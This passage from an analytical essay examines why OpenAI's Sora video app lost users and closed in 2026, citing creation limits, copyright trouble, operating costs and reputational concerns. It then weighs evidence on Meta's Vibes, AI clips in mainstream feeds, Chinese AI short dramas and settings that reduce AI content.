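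Sora's design also makes it a weak test of the superstimulus view. OpenAI said at launch that it had designed the app to maximize creation, not consumption, and that it wasn't optimizing for time spent in the feed. Its CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that most users should feel after six months that Sora had made their lives better, and that otherwise the company would change the app or, if that failed, withdraw it. A company that had tuned the same clips for watch time might have kept people longer, but we can't tell from Sora how much longer.

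Limits on creation may have discouraged the keenest users. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, people could make about five free clips a day. OpenAI began selling extra clips at the end of October for $4 per ten, according to RCTV. Users who wanted to make more than the free clips had to pay, watch other people's clips or leave.

Copyright is another possible cause. In the first weeks, people could make clips of famous characters and of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr., whose likeness OpenAI removed after his estate complained. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* cites trouble over franchise characters as one reason for the decline. If people came to make clips of characters like Homer Simpson and no longer could, they left because the product got worse.

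OpenAI's deal with Disney might have tested this explanation. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora, but TBPN Digest still called the partnership pending in March, so users may never have been able to make clips with the characters. RCTV takes the continuing fall in downloads as proof that even these characters couldn't bring people back, but that doesn't follow if users never had access to them.

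ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success* adds that some people dislike letting others put their faces into strange scenes. That reluctance hurts a social app like Sora more than a feed people watch alone, because clips of friends were part of what made Sora different from TikTok.

If people had left Sora for other AI feeds, that would mean they weren't tired of AI video, which would count against the view that habituation limits the damage. Neowin names Vibes as a rival, but the only figures on switching concern Kling, a video generator owned by Kuaishou. Bloomberg reported that Kling's weekly users rose by 4%, to 2.6 million, in the week after OpenAI announced Sora's closure. That is an increase of about 100,000 people, which is small compared with Sora's 4.7 million monthly users. But Sora was still running that week, and Kling is mainly a tool for making videos,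 so people who wanted something to watch had little reason to switch to it.

The quick decline also fits the idea that a feed is easier to leave when few of a person's friends use it. The decline doesn't mean that people scrolled less overall, since someone who had spent 13 minutes a day on Sora could have moved that time to TikTok.

### Why OpenAI closed the app

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it would close Sora, and the app shut down on April 26. Boredom was at most part of the reason. According to Jin and Toonkel, OpenAI was falling behind Anthropic in tools for programmers and businesses, wanted to tighten its spending before going public and needed Sora's chips for a new model. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes Altman giving a similar explanation, that the company had to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity"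 on other work.

Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to one unnamed person whom Jin and Toonkel cite. With 500,000 daily users, that would be a loss of $2 per user per day. For comparison, Meta took in $60.4 billion from its apps in the second quarter of 2026, when 3.6 billion people used them daily:

$60.4 billion ÷ (3.6 billion people × 91 days) ≈ $0.18 per person per day

Sora lost about 11 times as much per daily user as Meta earns. Part of the loss may have come from fixed costs, such as developing the model, so Sora might have lost less per user if it had been more popular. But advertising at Meta's rate per user would not have come close to covering the loss.

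Sora's cost problem also began before people lost interest. RCTV quotes Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, as calling the app's economics "currently completely unsustainable" in October 2025, when its audience was still growing. A devoted audience might have persuaded OpenAI to keep paying, so the decline in interest probably made it easier to close the app. But cost would stop being a reason to close it if generating video became cheap enough, while users' boredom would still be one.

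Reputation mattered too. Some employees thought an app built around engagement would hurt OpenAI's brand, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* reports that this concern grew inside the company as people filled the feed with low-quality clips. Such concern can restrain a company even if users don't leave. The restraint is probably stronger at a company that earns most of its money elsewhere than at one that depends on feeds for its revenue.

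### Meta's Vibes

Meta introduced Vibes a few days before Sora came out. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) describes a feed inside the Meta AI app where people can make clips or remix other people's by adding music or changing the style. Zuckerberg told investors on October 29 that retention was looking good (Meta, *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025).

That remark is weak evidence that people don't tire of such a feed. Zuckerberg gave no number, and Vibes was only about five weeks old. OpenAI could have sounded just as optimistic that week, since Sora's daily use didn't peak until November.

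Meta kept investing in its Vibes feed. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) reports that Meta was testing a separate app for it in February. The app notifies people when someone remixes their clip, according to a Meta help page. These notifications give people a reason to return besides enjoying the clips, so good retention on Vibes wouldn't by itself show that the clips stay entertaining.

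No figures for Vibes' users or retention in late 2026 appear to be public. In his opening remarks on Meta's July 2026 earnings call, Zuckerberg gave milestones for Instagram, Threads, WhatsApp and the Meta AI assistant, but not for Vibes. Companies usually publicize their successes, so the omission suggests Vibes isn't a big one. It could also mean that Vibes is too small to interest investors in a company with 3.6 billion daily users.

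### Generated content inside Instagram and Facebook

Meta has larger plans for its main apps. On the January 2026 call where he promised personalized content, Zuckerberg also described videos that viewers could tap to enter, and worlds or games that people could create with a prompt and share with friends, according to TechYes' *Mark zuckerberg meta earnings q4 2025*. People might tire more slowly of an interactive game than of a clip they only watch, but nobody has tested this on a feed.

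On a call in July, Zuckerberg said that Meta's new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to the posts its apps already show from people a user follows and from creators they don't. This could mean content that people prompt or content that a system makes for each viewer. Zuckerberg said it would make Meta's services much more useful and engaging. On the same call, the company reported measured gains from its changes to ranking, but he gave no test results for the generated content.

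The plan faces the same trade-off that ended Sora, since Meta can't rent out the chips it uses to make entertainment or use them for its AI assistants. Zuckerberg told analysts that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" and that other companies were offering to rent Meta's capacity for well above what Meta had paid for it. But Meta already sells advertising around its feeds, so unlike OpenAI it could recover some of the cost as soon as people watched for longer.

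### Are people watching the AI clips in ordinary feeds?

In a June 2026 test, Kapwing classed 59% of the videos on a new TikTok account as AI slop, so some mixed feeds already contain a lot of AI material. Kapwing sells video-editing software and gains publicity from such reports. It also counted the videos TikTok served, not the ones people watched. TikTok has little data on a new account, so it may show videos that have held other newcomers' attention. If so, many people must be watching AI clips to the end. But uploaders may also be producing so many that TikTok shows plenty of them before it adjusts to show fewer.

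Overall Instagram use shows no sign that AI clips are driving people away. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, reports that time per Instagram user reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes partly to better ranking. Unlike Meta's totals for the whole app, this average doesn't rise just because Instagram gains users, though it could rise if the lightest users left. Meta didn't say how much of the time people spent on AI clips, so the clips may have increased viewing or held it back.

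The most popular AI entertainment may be Chinese short dramas, serials whose episodes last a minute or two and tend to end on a cliffhanger. Studios increasingly use AI to make them, and reports in early 2026 put the audience for AI-made ones at about 600 million. But the China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, counted 662 million viewers of short dramas of all kinds at the end of 2024, so the figure for AI dramas may include anyone who has seen a single episode, or viewers of dramas with human actors.

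A count of viewers also doesn't show how many come back. If most do, that would be evidence against the idea that people get tired of AI video as a category. It would be weaker evidence that generated images are themselves compelling, because viewers who want to know what happens next in a story will watch the next episode even if the images have become dull. Sora's ten-second clips rarely had a continuing story to bring viewers back.

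### Settings that reduce AI content

Some platforms now let people ask to see less AI content. Pinterest introduced such a setting in October 2025 for categories where AI images are common, such as art and home decor, and TikTok announced a similar control a month later. Both reduce AI content without removing all of it, and both depend on the platform recognizing it, so a realistic clip without a label may get through.

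Other controls are more general. Instagram's "Your Algo" page lets people describe in words what they want to see, and Facebook's "Shape Your Feed" is similar. Meta says early results show over 80% retention among people who engage with the Facebook feature. But those people chose to use it, and Meta didn't give the period or say how many would have stayed without it.

Meta's test of hidden like counts suggested that many people keep whichever setting they are given, so even if few people choose to see less AI content, the rest may not be happy with it. A company could learn what people prefer by turning the AI filter on for a random group and seeing how many switch it off.
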